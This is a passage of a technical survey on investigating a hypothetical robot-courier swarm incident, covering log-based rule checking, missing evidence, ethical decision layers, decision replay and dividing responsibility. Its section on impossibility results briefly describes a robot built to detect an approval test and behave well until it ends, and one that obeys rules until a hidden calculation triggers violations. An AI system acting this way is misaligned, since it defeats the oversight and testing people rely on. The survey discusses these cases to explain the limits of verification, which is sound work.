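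| Time | Event | Robots waiting | *b* | ¬*b* ∨ *e* | ◇[0, 10] (¬*b* ∨ *e*) | *b* → ◇[0, 10] (¬*b* ∨ *e*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | R1 stops | 1 | False | True | True | True |
| 4 s | R2 stops | 2 | False | True | True | True |
| 7 s | R3 stops | 3 | False | True | True | True |
| 9 s | R4 stops | 4 | True | False | False | **False** |
| 12 s | R5 stops | 5 | True | False | False | **False** |
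| 25 s | R1 leaves | 4 | True | False | True | True |
| 27 s | R2 leaves | 3 | False | True | True | True |

The □ at the front means that the last column must be true in every row. It is false at 9 s and 12 s, so the group violated Rule B. The program could prove the violation at 19 s, before the blockage ended, because the entrance had been blocked for the full 10 seconds by then. At 25 s the last column is true again, although the entrance is still blocked, because the entrance clears two seconds later.

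The proof consists of eight entries, which record the start and end of each wait by R1, R2, R3 and R4, and the console's log from 9 s to 19 s. An investigator can check these by hand without trusting the program. R5's log is not needed, because the other four robots had already blocked the entrance. R5 may still be responsible, because responsibility depends on what caused the blockage as well as on whether there was one.

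Rule A gives a robot half a second to stop when a person comes within a metre, so it must be checked separately for each robot. Suppose R5 writes ten log entries a second, and first logs a person within a metre at 11.8 s and stationary wheels at 12.0 s. Each change may have happened up to a tenth of a second before R5 logged it, so R5 took between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds to stop. It then stood still until 34 s, so nobody who came near during that time could have caused a breach. The other four logs give the same result, so every robot followed Rule A even though the group broke Rule B.

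The table goes from 12 s to 25 s because no robot arrived or left in between. The program can assume this only if the robots' heartbeat entries continue through those 13 seconds.

### What a check costs

The amount of computation grows with the length of the record and the number of parts in the formula. Bundala and Ouaknine use the fact that "*p* until *q*" is true at an entry if *q* is true there, or if *p* is true there and "*p* until *q*" is true at the next entry. A program that starts at the last entry and works backwards can therefore fill in each cell of the table in one step. The time limits in the two hospital rules add little computation, because the program only has to store the time when the entrance is next clear and compare it with the limit.

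Rule A has five parts, counting the whole formula as one. With 100 robots that each write ten entries a second, an hour's record requires 100 × 5 × 36,000 = 18 million cells. A laptop could fill these within seconds. Verifying the same swarm before deployment could require checking more combinations of states than any computer can list.

Theorists also study whether many processors can efficiently share the work of checking a record, meaning that with enough processors, the time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the record's length. Doubling the length of the record then adds very little time.

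| Logic | What it can express | Can processors share the work efficiently? |
|---|---|---|
| Unary temporal logic | "Always", "at some point" and "next" | Yes, and more cheaply than for the other logics here |
| Linear temporal logic (LTL) | Also "until" | Yes |
| Metric temporal logic (MTL) | Also time limits | Yes, at the same theoretical cost as LTL |
| LTL with "exclusive or" | Also "either one or the other, but not both" | Probably not |

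*Efficient Parallel Path Checking for Linear-Time Temporal Logic With Past and Bounds* (2012) gave an efficient parallel method for LTL, including versions with past-time operators and bounds. Bundala and Ouaknine extended this to all of MTL, the logic that Rules A and B use. A single "exclusive or" is easy to rewrite with "and", "or" and "not", but nesting many of them can make the rewritten formula very large.

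These differences matter more to theorists than to accident investigators. Checking even LTL with "exclusive or" takes only polynomial time on a single processor, and an investigator can usually wait a few more seconds.

### When part of the record is missing

A simple checker can wrongly report a violation when the record ends before a deadline. Under Bundala and Ouaknine's definition, a statement about the future is false unless some later entry in the record makes it true. Suppose all the robots' recorders stopped at 15 s, when the entrance had been blocked since 9 s and the robots still had four seconds to move. No later entry would show the entrance clear, so the program would return "violated". A checker for real logs should return "inconclusive" in such cases.

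When logs are missing, the program needs a third value, unknown, alongside true and false. For Rule B, it can keep a lower count of the robots known to be waiting and a higher count that also includes every robot with a missing log, as if each had waited the whole time. The entrance was certainly blocked when the lower count is at least four and certainly clear when the higher count is below four. Otherwise, *b* is unknown.

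| | All five logs | R4's log lost | R4's and R5's logs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly blocked | 9–27 s | 12–25 s | Never |
| Possibly blocked | 9–27 s | 7–27 s | 4–27 s |
| Verdict on Rule B | Violated, proved at 19 s | Violated, proved at 22 s | Inconclusive |

Even without R4's log, the other logs show that four robots waited together from 12 s to 25 s. R4 may have been there too, but an extra robot could not have unblocked the entrance. The violation is therefore certain at 22 s, 10 s after R5 arrived.

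If R5's log is lost as well, investigators know of at most three robots waiting at once. The other two might have been at the door or in another street. Losing any other two logs has the same effect, but any four logs are enough to prove a violation. An inconclusive verdict is still useful, because investigators learn from it that finding either R4's log or R5's would show whether the robots broke the rule.

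Kekatos and colleagues explain that the entries a monitor receives can be enough to prove a violation even when others are missing, provided nobody has forged them. But while relevant entries may be missing, finding no violation doesn't prove that none occurred. When their monitor finds no violation, it therefore reports "no violation" only if it can account for all the evidence, and otherwise reports "unknown".

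Exceptions make a rule harder to check. To prove that the robots violated Rule B, investigators must also prove that no emergency stop was in force, which requires a complete log of emergency stops. If only the console logged them and its log is lost, the verdict is inconclusive even with five complete robot logs. Each exception therefore gives investigators another record to find, and rule-writers should make sure that more than one device keeps it.

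Investigators also need to know how many robots could have been there. If an unknown number of other couriers might have been at the hospital, the higher count has no limit and the verdict can never be "satisfied". Kekatos and colleagues tested how much this matters in a surveillance swarm of four drones, each of which had to watch its own sector. In some missions one drone left, and in others an attacker silenced one. A monitor that treated a silent drone as departed gave 24 false all-clears. One that treated it as still present gave none, but left 27 checks unresolved that a record of the departure would have settled. A monitor that had the drones' arrivals and departures as evidence avoided both problems. Investigators who took R5's missing log as proof that R5 was never at the hospital would risk the same kind of false all-clear.

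Regular beacons make a definite all-clear possible. In another of their tests, each drone sent about 364 bytes per reporting period, including a 24-byte beacon with its latest event number. Leaving out the beacon cut the data sent by less than 7% but led to 25 false all-clears in 72 checks. With the beacon, the monitor gave no false all-clears but returned "unknown" in 26 of 69 checks.

### Why a live monitor must sometimes say "unknown"

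Kekatos and colleagues also prove that no monitor that needs evidence from several robots can guarantee a correct, definite verdict by a deadline if an attacker can block messages.

The proof compares two situations in which the monitor has the same data. R1, R2 and R3 are waiting at the hospital in both. In the first, R4 is waiting too, but somebody has jammed its messages. In the second, R4 never came. The monitor must therefore give the same answer in both. "Blocked" is wrong if R4 never came and "clear" is wrong if it did, so the only safe answer is "unknown".

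Investigators can avoid this dilemma by waiting until they have R4's log. But if a fire has destroyed every copy, they'll need a witness or camera footage.

A live monitor can also give a definite verdict about an earlier period. If R1, R2 and R3 have reported everything up to 20 s but R4 only up to 15 s, the monitor can safely report on the first 15 seconds and wait for the rest. Kekatos and colleagues' monitor does this. Investigators who receive the logs one at a time could use the same approach, as long as they state the period each verdict covers.

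### Methods for whole groups

Checks on individual robots can miss every violation of a swarm-level rule. Kekatos and colleagues tested this on a simulated swarm of four drones. The rules set a shared limit on emissions, required authorisation before a drone entered a sensitive zone, and prohibited the swarm from assembling a particular combination of intelligence. Separate checks on each drone missed all nine violations because only the swarm as a whole broke the rules.

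Writing a separate program for every member of a swarm is laborious and error-prone. *Swarm Mentality* (Kempa, Cramer and Frank, 2022) describes a NASA design that generates the individual monitors from a single rule about the whole swarm. In its example, four spacecraft use GPS signals to study the upper atmosphere. Each signal that any of them can see must be monitored by at least one spacecraft, and the rule allows five time steps for messages to arrive.

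The software expands the rule into 32 checks, one for each GPS channel. It then goes through the formula once for each spacecraft, marking which values that spacecraft can measure itself and which must come from others by radio. Each monitor has 576 logical operations, few enough to run in real time.

Kempa and colleagues also add a way to count members, which they call an "N-out-of-M" property. For example, such a property might require at least 75% of the swarm to have more than 80% battery charge. Their software counts the members before it evaluates the temporal formula, much as the hospital checker turns the number of waiting robots into *b*. Another feature would let a group of members outvote one whose report they dispute. That could help a swarm decide what to do next, but an accident record should keep the outvoted robot's report.

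The GPS rule was tested in a simulation that used real GPS data from a European satellite mission. The spacecraft covered 93.31% of the visible signals on average and met the rule 81.99% of the time. Coverage fell short the remaining 18% of the time because the spacecraft's software balanced coverage against observing interesting features, and the monitor identified these periods.

The main weakness for an investigator is that the monitor is "not robust to missing information". By default it uses the last value it received. If the message that R2 had left the hospital never arrived, such a monitor would keep counting R2 as present. Investigators could use the same rule, but they should replace the last known values with those from R2's recovered log, or with "unknown" if there is no log.

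In *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, Costantini (2024) instead has software agents check their own behaviour and try to correct it. For example, an agent that controls a building's heating might check every ten minutes during office hours that the temperature is between 19 and 21°C, and switch to the cheapest suitable energy source if it is not. Such an agent can miss a brief violation between two checks. A program that checks a finished record avoids this problem because it can test every entry.

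Costantini's language doesn't allow one temporal operator inside another, so a programmer couldn't write Rule B in it directly. But a past event can start a check. Once the agent has recorded that the entrance became blocked at time *T*, a constraint can require the entrance to be clear at some point before *T* + 10. An emergency stop would be a "breaking event", which cancels the requirement. Rule B, however, restarts the 10 seconds when the stop ends, so the programmer would have to add another constraint for that case.

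These constraints can also refer to an agent's goals and plans, for example by making it drop a goal that its user has not approved. Investigators could check such a constraint later only if the agent had logged its goals. Costantini tested the approach on a software agent that managed a queue of up to 500 requests and had to prevent duplicates. The agent ran about as fast as an ordinary Prolog program with short queues and faster with longer ones. The experiment shows that the checks need not slow an agent down, but it involved no robots and no recorded incident.

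Some newer methods check where the members of a group are and how they communicate. *Monitoring Spatially Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems with Alternating Finite Automata* (2025) uses simulated drones that fly among obstacles and, under one rule, must reconnect within a second if they become isolated from the swarm. A program checks this rule both during the flight and afterwards, on the complete trajectories. An accident investigator would do essentially the second kind of check, but on real logs.

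Investigators may also want to know how many robots had to pass on a message before it reached R5. *Monitoring Diameters of Causal Communication Graph with Spatio-Temporal Logic* (2026) describes how to check that such chains stay below a certain length. In tests on artificial traces, checking the chains that led to one robot took an average of 17 milliseconds per time step with up to 30 robots, and 142 milliseconds with 50. Checking the chains to all 50 robots would take roughly 50 times as long, or about seven seconds per step, which is too slow for a single live monitor. An investigator could still check a 34-second incident, recorded at ten steps a second, in about 40 minutes.

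Clock differences complicate all of these checks. *Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock* (2026) presents a method for monitoring continuous signals from machines whose clocks drift apart, and tests it on up to 50 machines. Bonakdarpour and colleagues give up some accuracy for speed. They tested six formulas on randomly generated traces, and two of the formulas, like Rule B, require a response within a time limit. They also tested a rule that drones in a swarm must keep apart.

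At the hospital, a clock error of half a second does not change the verdict, because the blockage lasted 8 seconds longer than the rule allows. If the logged duration had been 10.3 seconds, the verdict would have to be inconclusive.

We found no test of any of these methods on the logs of a real swarm accident. The closest are the checks of complete trajectories from a simulator.

### Why no checker can vouch for every robot

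A hospital deciding whether to let the couriers return wants to know whether they will always follow the rules. *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021) proves that no general-purpose checker can answer this kind of question for every robot.

The first proof concerns robots with unlimited memory. A courier robot, for example, could obey every rule while it runs an unrelated calculation in the background, 100 steps at a time. If the calculation ever finishes, the robot starts to break the rules. Predicting whether it will always obey them therefore requires working out whether the calculation will finish. This is the halting problem, and mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can solve it for all programs.

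Real robots have limited memory, so van Leeuwen and Wiedermann give another proof that also applies to them. It concerns a module that decides whether sending an instruction will obey a rule when one robot is about to send it to another. They call a module feasible if the time and memory it needs stay within limits set by the size of its input.

The proof then uses a robot designed to do the opposite of what the module predicts. When it meets another robot with the same program, it asks the module whether its own next instruction will be ethical. If the module answers yes, the robot sends an unethical instruction, and if the module answers no, it sends an ethical one, so the module is wrong either way. No feasible module can therefore be right about every robot in every situation. This holds even if the module isn't a computer program, as long as it always gives the same answer to the same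 question.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The module must always answer yes or no, and never "I don't know".
- A robot can read the program, internal state and situation of the robot it is about to instruct, and can consult the module.
- Programmers can combine parts of valid programs, and every valid program can run on some robot.
- In at least one of an agreed list of exceptional situations, a robot can choose between an instruction that obeys the rule and one that breaks it.

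Most of these assumptions are reasonable in a general theory, but a courier company doesn't have to accept them all. It could keep the checking module out of the robots' reach or allow the module to answer "I don't know", and either change would block this proof. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann also suggest limiting which programs are allowed. Their result rules out a single checker that works for all programs, including ones written to defeat it, but it may still be possible to prove that one particular courier program obeys Rule A.

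The contrary robot is a contrived example, but a manufacturer who knew exactly how an approval test worked could build a similar robot, with software that detected the test and behaved well until it was over.

Neither proof applies to trace checking, because it doesn't have to predict anything. When investigators run the check, R5's decision to stop at 12 s is already in the log, and R5 can't change it in response to the verdict. The halting problem doesn't arise either, since a finished record has a last entry and the checking program has only a finite number of cells to fill in. Investigators need only R5's log and the rules, not its program.

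For the same reason, a good record does not prove that a robot will keep obeying the rules. The courier with the background calculation might obey every rule for a year, and a trace checker would correctly return "satisfied" for each day, but the calculation could finish the next morning and trigger a violation. Ordinary couriers are unlikely to contain such a trigger, but they may meet a situation that never came up during that year, or receive a software update that changes how they behave in familiar ones.

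## Checking whether each robot decided correctly on what it knew

A trace checker does not show whether a robot chose well, because a robot can choose only on the information it has. Suppose that at 10 s R5 could either drive to the hospital entrance or wait across the street, and had detected only two of the four robots at the door. As far as R5 knew, there was room for a third, so driving to the entrance was a good decision, even though it put a fifth robot in a blocked entrance.

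A robot can also satisfy a rule despite making the wrong decision. Suppose R3 detects a person 80 centimetres away and its software wrongly decides to drive on, but a wheel jams and stops the robot within the half second that Rule A allows. The checker returns "satisfied", even though the same software error could make R3 drive on next time.

To tell such cases apart, investigators need to know what the robot believed, which options it had and how it compared them. Few robots log any of this, and the draft standard for ethical black boxes does not require robots to log their decisions.

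### A robot that logs its reasoning

*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes an ethical layer for NAO, a small humanoid robot. The robot's ordinary software sets a goal, breaks it into tasks and turns each task into movements. The ethical layer sits between the tasks and the movements and has four modules.

The simulation module predicts the outcome of each candidate task. It scores how close a person would get to danger, how close the robot would get to danger and to its objective, and how far the robot would have to walk. If every candidate would let the person get too close to danger, the planner module adds three more, each a point on the person's predicted path where the robot could stand in the way. The decision module then picks a task, and the recorder logs what the other three modules did. The planner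 allows the layer to propose a rescue that the ordinary software never suggested, as well as reject bad tasks.

Bremner and colleagues used Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics as the rules, which tell a robot to protect humans, obey them, and protect itself, in that order. The researchers chose these laws because they are simple and well known, but do not recommend them for real robots. The decision module first compares two tasks on the person's safety. If the tasks tie, it compares how well each carries out any order the robot has been given, and if they tie again, it compares the robot's own safety. Walking distance or waiting time settles any remaining tie.

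Two tasks tie on a measure if both meet its threshold. If the safety threshold is 1.5 metres, a task that keeps the person 1.6 metres from danger ties with one that keeps them 3 metres away. If both tasks fall short, the one with the greater distance wins, so 1.4 metres beats 1.2. An earlier version of the layer combined all the scores into one number, which is faster to compute. But an investigator would struggle to learn much from a log showing only that one task scored 0.73 and another 0.71.

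The recorder stores the positions of people and objects, the candidate tasks and their scores. It also stores the robot's beliefs in each cycle, the rule it applied, the result of each comparison and the chosen task, all with timestamps. This record is much stronger evidence than the phrase "person within 1 m" in R5's log.

### Five experiments with two NAOs

Bremner and colleagues tested the layer in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena with two objects, A, which they declared dangerous, and B, which they declared safe. One NAO robot had the ethical layer, and a second NAO without the layer played the person.

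| "Person" | Robot's objective | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | A | Went to B |
| Standing still | A, on the person's order | Went to A |
| Walking to A | B | Blocked the person's path, then went to B |
| Walking to A | A, on the person's order | Blocked the person's path, then went to A |
| Walking to A, with extra rules on waiting and walking | B | Blocked the path closer to A, then went to B |

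An investigator could see from the log of the third experiment why the robot chose its destination. The robot had five possible destinations: A, B and three points on the person's path. Going to A, B or the farthest of the three points would have let the person get too close to danger. Going to either of the other two points would have protected the person, and the robot chose the one that was safer for itself.

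The robot then reached the person from the side because the simulated walking times were wrong. The rescue still worked because the layer made a new decision about once a second and corrected the robot's course. In the fifth experiment, an extra rule favoured arriving early and waiting, and the robot met the person directly on the path.

These experiments are demonstrations more than measurements. Bremner and colleagues report one trial of each and call it representative of several, but give no success rate. Four cameras around the arena tracked both robots 30 times a second, so the experiments hardly tested perception. The "person" moved at two centimetres a second, which gave the layer far more time than a courier would have at a hospital door.

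### Proving that the layer picks the best option

Engineers can check part of such a layer before anyone deploys it. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, proved that an earlier design, the "consequence engine", always picks the option its rules rank best. The engine gives each predicted outcome a severity, for example 0 if someone is safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into a hole. It considers humans first and keeps an action *a* only if

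*S*(*a*) ≤ *S*(*a′*) for every other action *a′*,

where *S* is the total severity for all the humans. It then repeats the test for robots, using only the actions that are left. If driving on would let a person fall into the hole, *S* is 10. Standing in the person's way would cause a collision, so *S* is 4, and the engine keeps that action even though the robot gets hit too.

The proof used a model checker, a program that works through every state a system can reach. Dennis and colleagues gave the engine four abstract actions. Each could have any combination of four bad outcomes: a human in the hole, a robot in the hole, a human in a collision and a robot in a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four. They proved that whenever the engine selected an action that would put a human in the hole, every other action would have done so too, and they proved similar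 results for the other outcomes.

They also put the engine in a simulated world, a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle and two people who might walk towards the hole. They could not prove that nobody would fall, because one of the two people fell with a probability of about 72%. The robot's first move took it to a far corner, the closest it could safely get to its goal, before it could tell that anyone was in danger. The hole then lay between the robot and that person. Each of the robot's choices was correct given what it knew, even when the person fell.

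In earlier trials with real e-puck robots, the robot saved a lone "human" every time. When there were two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Dennis and colleagues think these results differ from the grid results mainly because the grid was crude, letting a robot cross any distance in one step. They also rewrote the engine for the model checker, so the proof does not cover the program that ran on the e-pucks.

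Bremner and colleagues narrowed this gap with software that automatically translates the NAO's decision rules for the model checker. With two candidate tasks, each of three properties based on Asimov's laws took less than a minute to prove. With three candidates, the researchers gave up after a week. They succeeded only after assuming that if task 1 beats task 2 and task 2 beats task 3, task 1 also beats task 3. Each proof then took about three days and covered 1.7 million states.

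In the rescue experiments, the robot had five candidate tasks. An investigator has a far easier job, because checking one logged decision means comparing ten pairs of tasks.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof covers the choice of action but not the predictions it is based on. The NAO's simulation assumes that a person walks straight to an object without knowing which objects are dangerous. If the person turns round halfway, the predictions will be wrong, even though the layer ranks them correctly. The 2015 engine also looks only one action ahead, so it can move the robot into a position from which every next action is bad.

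The proof also does not cover the sensors. The model checker tries every combination of beliefs the robot might have, so the result holds for any sensor readings, but the checker does not test whether any of those beliefs are true.

The rules themselves can also be wrong. Dennis and Fisher (2024) give an example from their own work in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*. They programmed a smart home to follow the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids, among other things, using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. In the example, a fire broke out at night and people needed light to find their way out. Dennis and Fisher had given people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because of the electricity used. The total was positive, but the lights counted as a bad consequence that served as the means of escape, so the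 rules did not permit the evacuation.

The software had followed its rules exactly. Dennis and Fisher think many people asked to approve those rules would have missed the problem. They recommend also testing rules in specific scenarios, such as a fire by day and by night. They add that the 2019 proof did not check whether the chosen priorities matched the values of the people concerned.

### Making R5's decision again

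If R5 had an ethical layer like the NAO's, investigators could test its decision at 10 s by making it again. Suppose the couriers' rules were to avoid a fourth robot at the door and, if that was settled, to deliver as early as possible. R5 had logged two robots waiting, and these two options:

| Option | Predicted robots at the entrance | Predicted delay to the delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the entrance | 3 | None |
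| Wait across the street | 2 | 40 s |

Investigators would first establish which software version made the decision, since the version can change within a single log. *A Semantic Autonomy Framework for VLM-Integrated Indoor Mobile Robots* (2026) reports a session of 85 recorded decisions, 63 under one version and 22 under the next. Investigators would also need the thresholds and the order of the rules, since the NAO's decision module uses the first rule that applies.

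Rebuilding the rules from the documentation would be risky. The formal definition of the safety comparison in Bremner and colleagues' manuscript is reversed, so following it literally would produce a robot that favours leaving people closer to danger. Their explanation in words and the robot's behaviour show that this is a writing error.

Investigators next restore R5's beliefs and the options it had. These beliefs include memories. In a later session of the same indoor robot project, 33 decisions reused links between instructions and places that the system had stored earlier. Investigators should check for missing evidence before they start. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) describes a test for software agents that rates the replay of each recorded decision as possible, degraded or impossible and lists the missing evidence. The test checks only whether the evidence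 is there, and the paper leaves the replay itself for later work.

Investigators then run the same decision module on the restored data and compare its choice with the logged one. Here both should be "drive to the entrance", because three robots do not block it and the delivery arrives sooner. If the choices differ, the module version may be wrong, an input may be missing, or someone may have altered the log.

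The logged choice may also not be a decision. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) describes software that filled in a default answer whenever it could not find a valid one in an agent's output. The records did not distinguish these defaults from real choices. Similarly, if a courier robot stops whenever its software crashes, its log could make the stop look like a decision.

Matching choices show that R5 followed its rules. The investigators still have to find out why a fifth robot drove to a blocked door. The error could have arisen at four points.

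| Where the error entered | What investigators would find | How far anyone has shown this |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | R5 logged two robots waiting, but the other logs show four | Inferred from the design |
| Prediction | R5 logged four waiting, but predicted only three after its arrival | Partly demonstrated: Bremner and colleagues noticed the misjudged walking times |
| Rules | R5 predicted five, and the re-run also chooses the entrance | Reading the reasoning from a log demonstrated; the re-run inferred |
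| Execution | The log and the re-run both choose the street, but the wheels went to the door | Inferred from the design |

The error was in perception. Investigators can confirm that it affected the outcome by changing R5's count from two to four and rerunning the decision. The layer should then predict five robots at the entrance and choose the street. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023) applies similar questions to a car's decision-making after a simulated crash, to separate the effect of a misidentified pedestrian from the car's own choices. The answers also help to divide blame.

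Bremner and colleagues read the NAO's decisions from its logs but do not report re-running them. *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating* (2026) describes a small step towards a re-run, in which software replayed two recorded observations of a gauge. In the first, the gauge was recorded as normal, and the software decided to keep monitoring. In the second, it was recorded as abnormal, and the software detected the contradiction and decided to verify. The paper presents this as a demonstration that the process works from start to finish, and states that it is not an evaluation of a robot.

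Re-running a robot's decision also does not reproduce the rest of the incident. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a test for software agents that resets their whole environment to its state just before a chosen step, replaces one action and lets the agent carry on. Nobody can reset a hospital entrance this way. Re-running R5's decision with better information would show that it would have waited across the street, but the other four robots would still have blocked the door.

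At one decision a second, the five couriers made about 116 decisions while they waited, so a program would have to re-run them. Every decision might be correct. If R4 had also detected only two robots at the door, both it and R5 could have correctly concluded that there was room for one more. We found no published test of an ethical layer on a swarm. The NAO's simulation predicts one person walking in a straight line, and for a swarm it would need to predict neighbours that are making the same kind of decision at the same moment.

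The inquiry should also continue when a robot decided correctly on poor information. R5 could have asked the other robots how many were waiting, or its designers could have given it a sensor for counting those waiting. If the inquiry stopped there, anyone who built robots that knew very little could easily defend themselves by saying the robots did the right thing on what they knew.

### Controllers that log no reasons

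These checks depend on explicit rules. A neural network that turns camera images directly into wheel commands has no list of options and no rule to log, and Bremner and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to extract a humanlike explanation from one. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* says that engineers can verify explicit rules before use, but that such rules work best in limited settings where the designers can predict what decisions will arise. The decisions a robot faces on a busy pavement are hard to predict.

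Investigators can still re-run a network if they have the exact version, the original inputs and any random numbers it used. Getting the same choice would confirm that the network made it, but wouldn't explain why. They could then edit the input, for example by removing the person from R5's camera image. If the network still chooses to stop, the person was probably not the reason. This test gives weaker evidence than changing a count from two to four, because the edited image may be unlike anything in the network's training data, and the network may respond to the editing itself.

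When a decision depends partly on chance, a single re-run can't show whether it was typical. If a network stops the robot in 97 of 100 re-runs, driving on would be a very unusual choice. Many robots will combine deterministic control with control that involves chance. In the indoor robot session, 75 of the 85 decisions took a deterministic path, on which the same software and data should always give the same result.

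Another approach, described in *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), doesn't need logged reasons. It starts from a record of the incident, a mathematical model of the surroundings, and the controller itself, whose intentions are unknown. It then looks for evidence that the controller was acting to bring about a particular outcome by considering other controllers the robot could have had. The paper's example is a car that hits a pedestrian. The result is only as good as the model, which has to include everything relevant, such as the road conditions and how the car handles.

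### Explanations written from the log

A language model can turn a log of thousands of entries into plain English. Fernández-Becerra and colleagues added one to their recorder, which sent hashes to a blockchain and which they tested in a simulated hospital. A program first filters the log and rewrites the entries in simpler terms. When someone asks a question, the system finds the most relevant passages and gives them to Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, which writes the answer.

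The system answered 16 questions about each of three journeys, six times over, giving 288 answers. A stronger model, GPT-4, marked each answer right or wrong against a reference answer. At least 75% of the answers were correct on every journey. The system did well on questions about whether the robot had changed its route and why. It did worse on questions about goals and locations, with only a little over half of those answers correct on the simplest journey, and it often got the robot's starting position wrong. On the journey where a blocked door forced the robot to give up a goal, the system sometimes failed to report that the goal had been cancelled, which would matter more to an investigator than most of the other answers.

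Seventeen people also rated 48 of the explanations, mostly very favourably. They rated whether each one was understandable, satisfactory, detailed, complete and useful, but not whether it was true. Fernández-Becerra and colleagues report a very high reliability score of 0.98 for these ratings, which means that the five ratings rose and fell together, not that the explanations were accurate.

A newer language model would probably make fewer mistakes, but it would still take no part in the robot's decision, which is the larger problem. It reads the log afterwards and writes an explanation that fits it, and Fernández-Becerra and colleagues warn that such models can produce plausible but inaccurate answers. Some of the "reasons" are already guesses when they reach the model, because the filtering program infers an obstacle from a jump in the planned route together with the laser readings. This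 was a good guess in the simulation, since the researchers had put the obstacles there.

R5's log might show that the message "entrance full" arrived from R4 at 11.9 s and that R5 stopped at 12.0 s with a person within a metre. A language model could write that R5 stopped because R4 had warned it that the entrance was full. This explanation is consistent with both times, but R5's software may not have read the message before R5 stopped. Investigators can treat the explanation as a hypothesis and test it by rerunning the decision once without the message and once without the person. If R5 stops in the first run and drives on in the second, it stopped because of the person.

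## Dividing responsibility among robots, makers and operators

Investigators may know what each courier robot did and why, and still be unable to tell the patient which one caused the harm. Under the usual counterfactual test, an event caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If each robot stopped independently, because people were near it, investigators can apply this test by imagining the incident without each robot in turn.

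| Robot absent | Entrance blocked | Length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9–27 s | 18 s |
| R1 | 12–27 s | 15 s |
| R2, R3 or R4 | 12–25 s | 13 s |
| R5 | 9–25 s | 16 s |

Rule B allows 10 seconds, so the group breaks it in every row. By this test, none of the robots caused the violation, although only waiting robots were blocking the door. The test fails because there was one more robot than it took to block the door. Removing any two would have prevented the violation, since three robots leave room to pass.

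### Degrees of responsibility

In 2004, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a number. Their main example is an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. No single vote decided the result, yet the votes clearly produced it. Chockler and Halpern therefore count how many other votes would have to change before one voter's choice became decisive. The degree of responsibility is

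1/(*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed. Those changes must leave the outcome as it was, so that only the event under examination tips it. An event that can never become decisive in this way has degree 0. At 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before one more could turn the result, so each voter has degree 1/6. At 6–5, every winning vote is already decisive and has degree 1.

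Without R5, the entrance would still be blocked for 16 seconds, but removing R1 as well would prevent the violation. That is one other change, so *k* is 1 and R1's degree is 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 for each of the other four. None of the five broke a duty, because each stopped for people, as Rule A required, and no rule required a courier to count the others.

The five degrees of 1/2 add up to 2.5, so they cannot be read as shares. Degrees also shrink as the number of robots grows. If *n* identical robots all wait long enough, each has degree 1/(*n* − 3), so 100 robots at the door would have 1/97 each, though the blockage would be no milder. A low degree means that an event had many substitutes, and almost every robot in a large swarm has many substitutes.

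An insurer who needs shares of responsibility could use the Shapley value, which *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) applies to this problem. It averages the difference each party makes by joining, over every order in which the parties could have joined, and the shares add up to 1. Each courier would get 1/5. The Shapley value also uses information that Chockler and Halpern's degree leaves out. Suppose parties 1 and 3 could have prevented an accident together, and so could parties 2 and 3. All three have degree 1/2, although both pairs needed party 3.

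### When one robot stops because of another

Suppose R1 stopped for a person, but R2 to R5 logged their reason as "robot ahead stopped". Each of those four would have driven on if the robot ahead of it had.

| Robot that does not stop | Robots still waiting | Entrance blocked? |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | None | No |
| R2 | R1 | No |
| R3 | R1, R2 | No |
| R4 | R1, R2, R3 | No |
| R5 | R1, R2, R3, R4 | Yes, for 16 s |

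R1 to R4 are now each decisive, with degree 1, and R5 has degree 0. Only the logged reason has changed; the robots' movements and times are the same as before. If a manufacturer leaves this reason out, as the draft standard for ethical black boxes allows, investigators cannot use the log to tell the two cases apart. Investigators should also test the reason by re-running R2's decision without R1 in front of it.

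Whether R5's degree of responsibility is 0 depends on which definition of a cause investigators use. Under Chockler and Halpern's basic definition, the degree is 1/2, because the definition allows an imaginary case in which R4 drives on and R5 stops anyway. That case contradicts the assumption that R5 stops only because of R4. Under another version they discuss, which rules out such unreasonable cases, R5's degree is 0.

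Halpern later tightened the definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). Investigators may now hold other events only at the values they actually had, and must drop from a joint cause any event it does not need. R5's degree of responsibility is again 0, because every set of changes that includes R5 and prevents the blockage would also work without R5. Halpern admits that he knows no convincing way to prove any definition right, and settles for showing that his is useful. A report that gives a robot's degree of responsibility should therefore name the definition used to calculate it.

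### A silent console and a missing rule

If the console had been required, in the case where the robots stopped independently, to order them to disperse once the entrance had been blocked for 5 seconds, the order would have been due at 14 s. If clearing takes 3 seconds, sending the order then would have freed the entrance at 17 s, after a blockage of 8 seconds, and the group would have kept to Rule B. The console sent no order. Because the order alone would have prevented the violation, the console's failure to send it has degree 1, and would also be a breach of duty. Each robot still has degree 1/2, because any four of them would have broken the rule without the console's order.

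But many other omissions also have degree 1. The maker could have programmed a fourth courier to wait across the street, and the architect could have designed a wider door. Counterfactual reasoning alone doesn't justify limiting the inquiry to the console, so investigators have to ask who had a duty to act.

| Party | What would have been different | Degree | Breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot | It stays away | 1/2 | No |
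| Console | It orders dispersal at 14 s | 1 | Yes |
| Maker | A fourth courier waits elsewhere | 1 | Only if a contract, a standard or the maker's own risk assessment called for such a rule |
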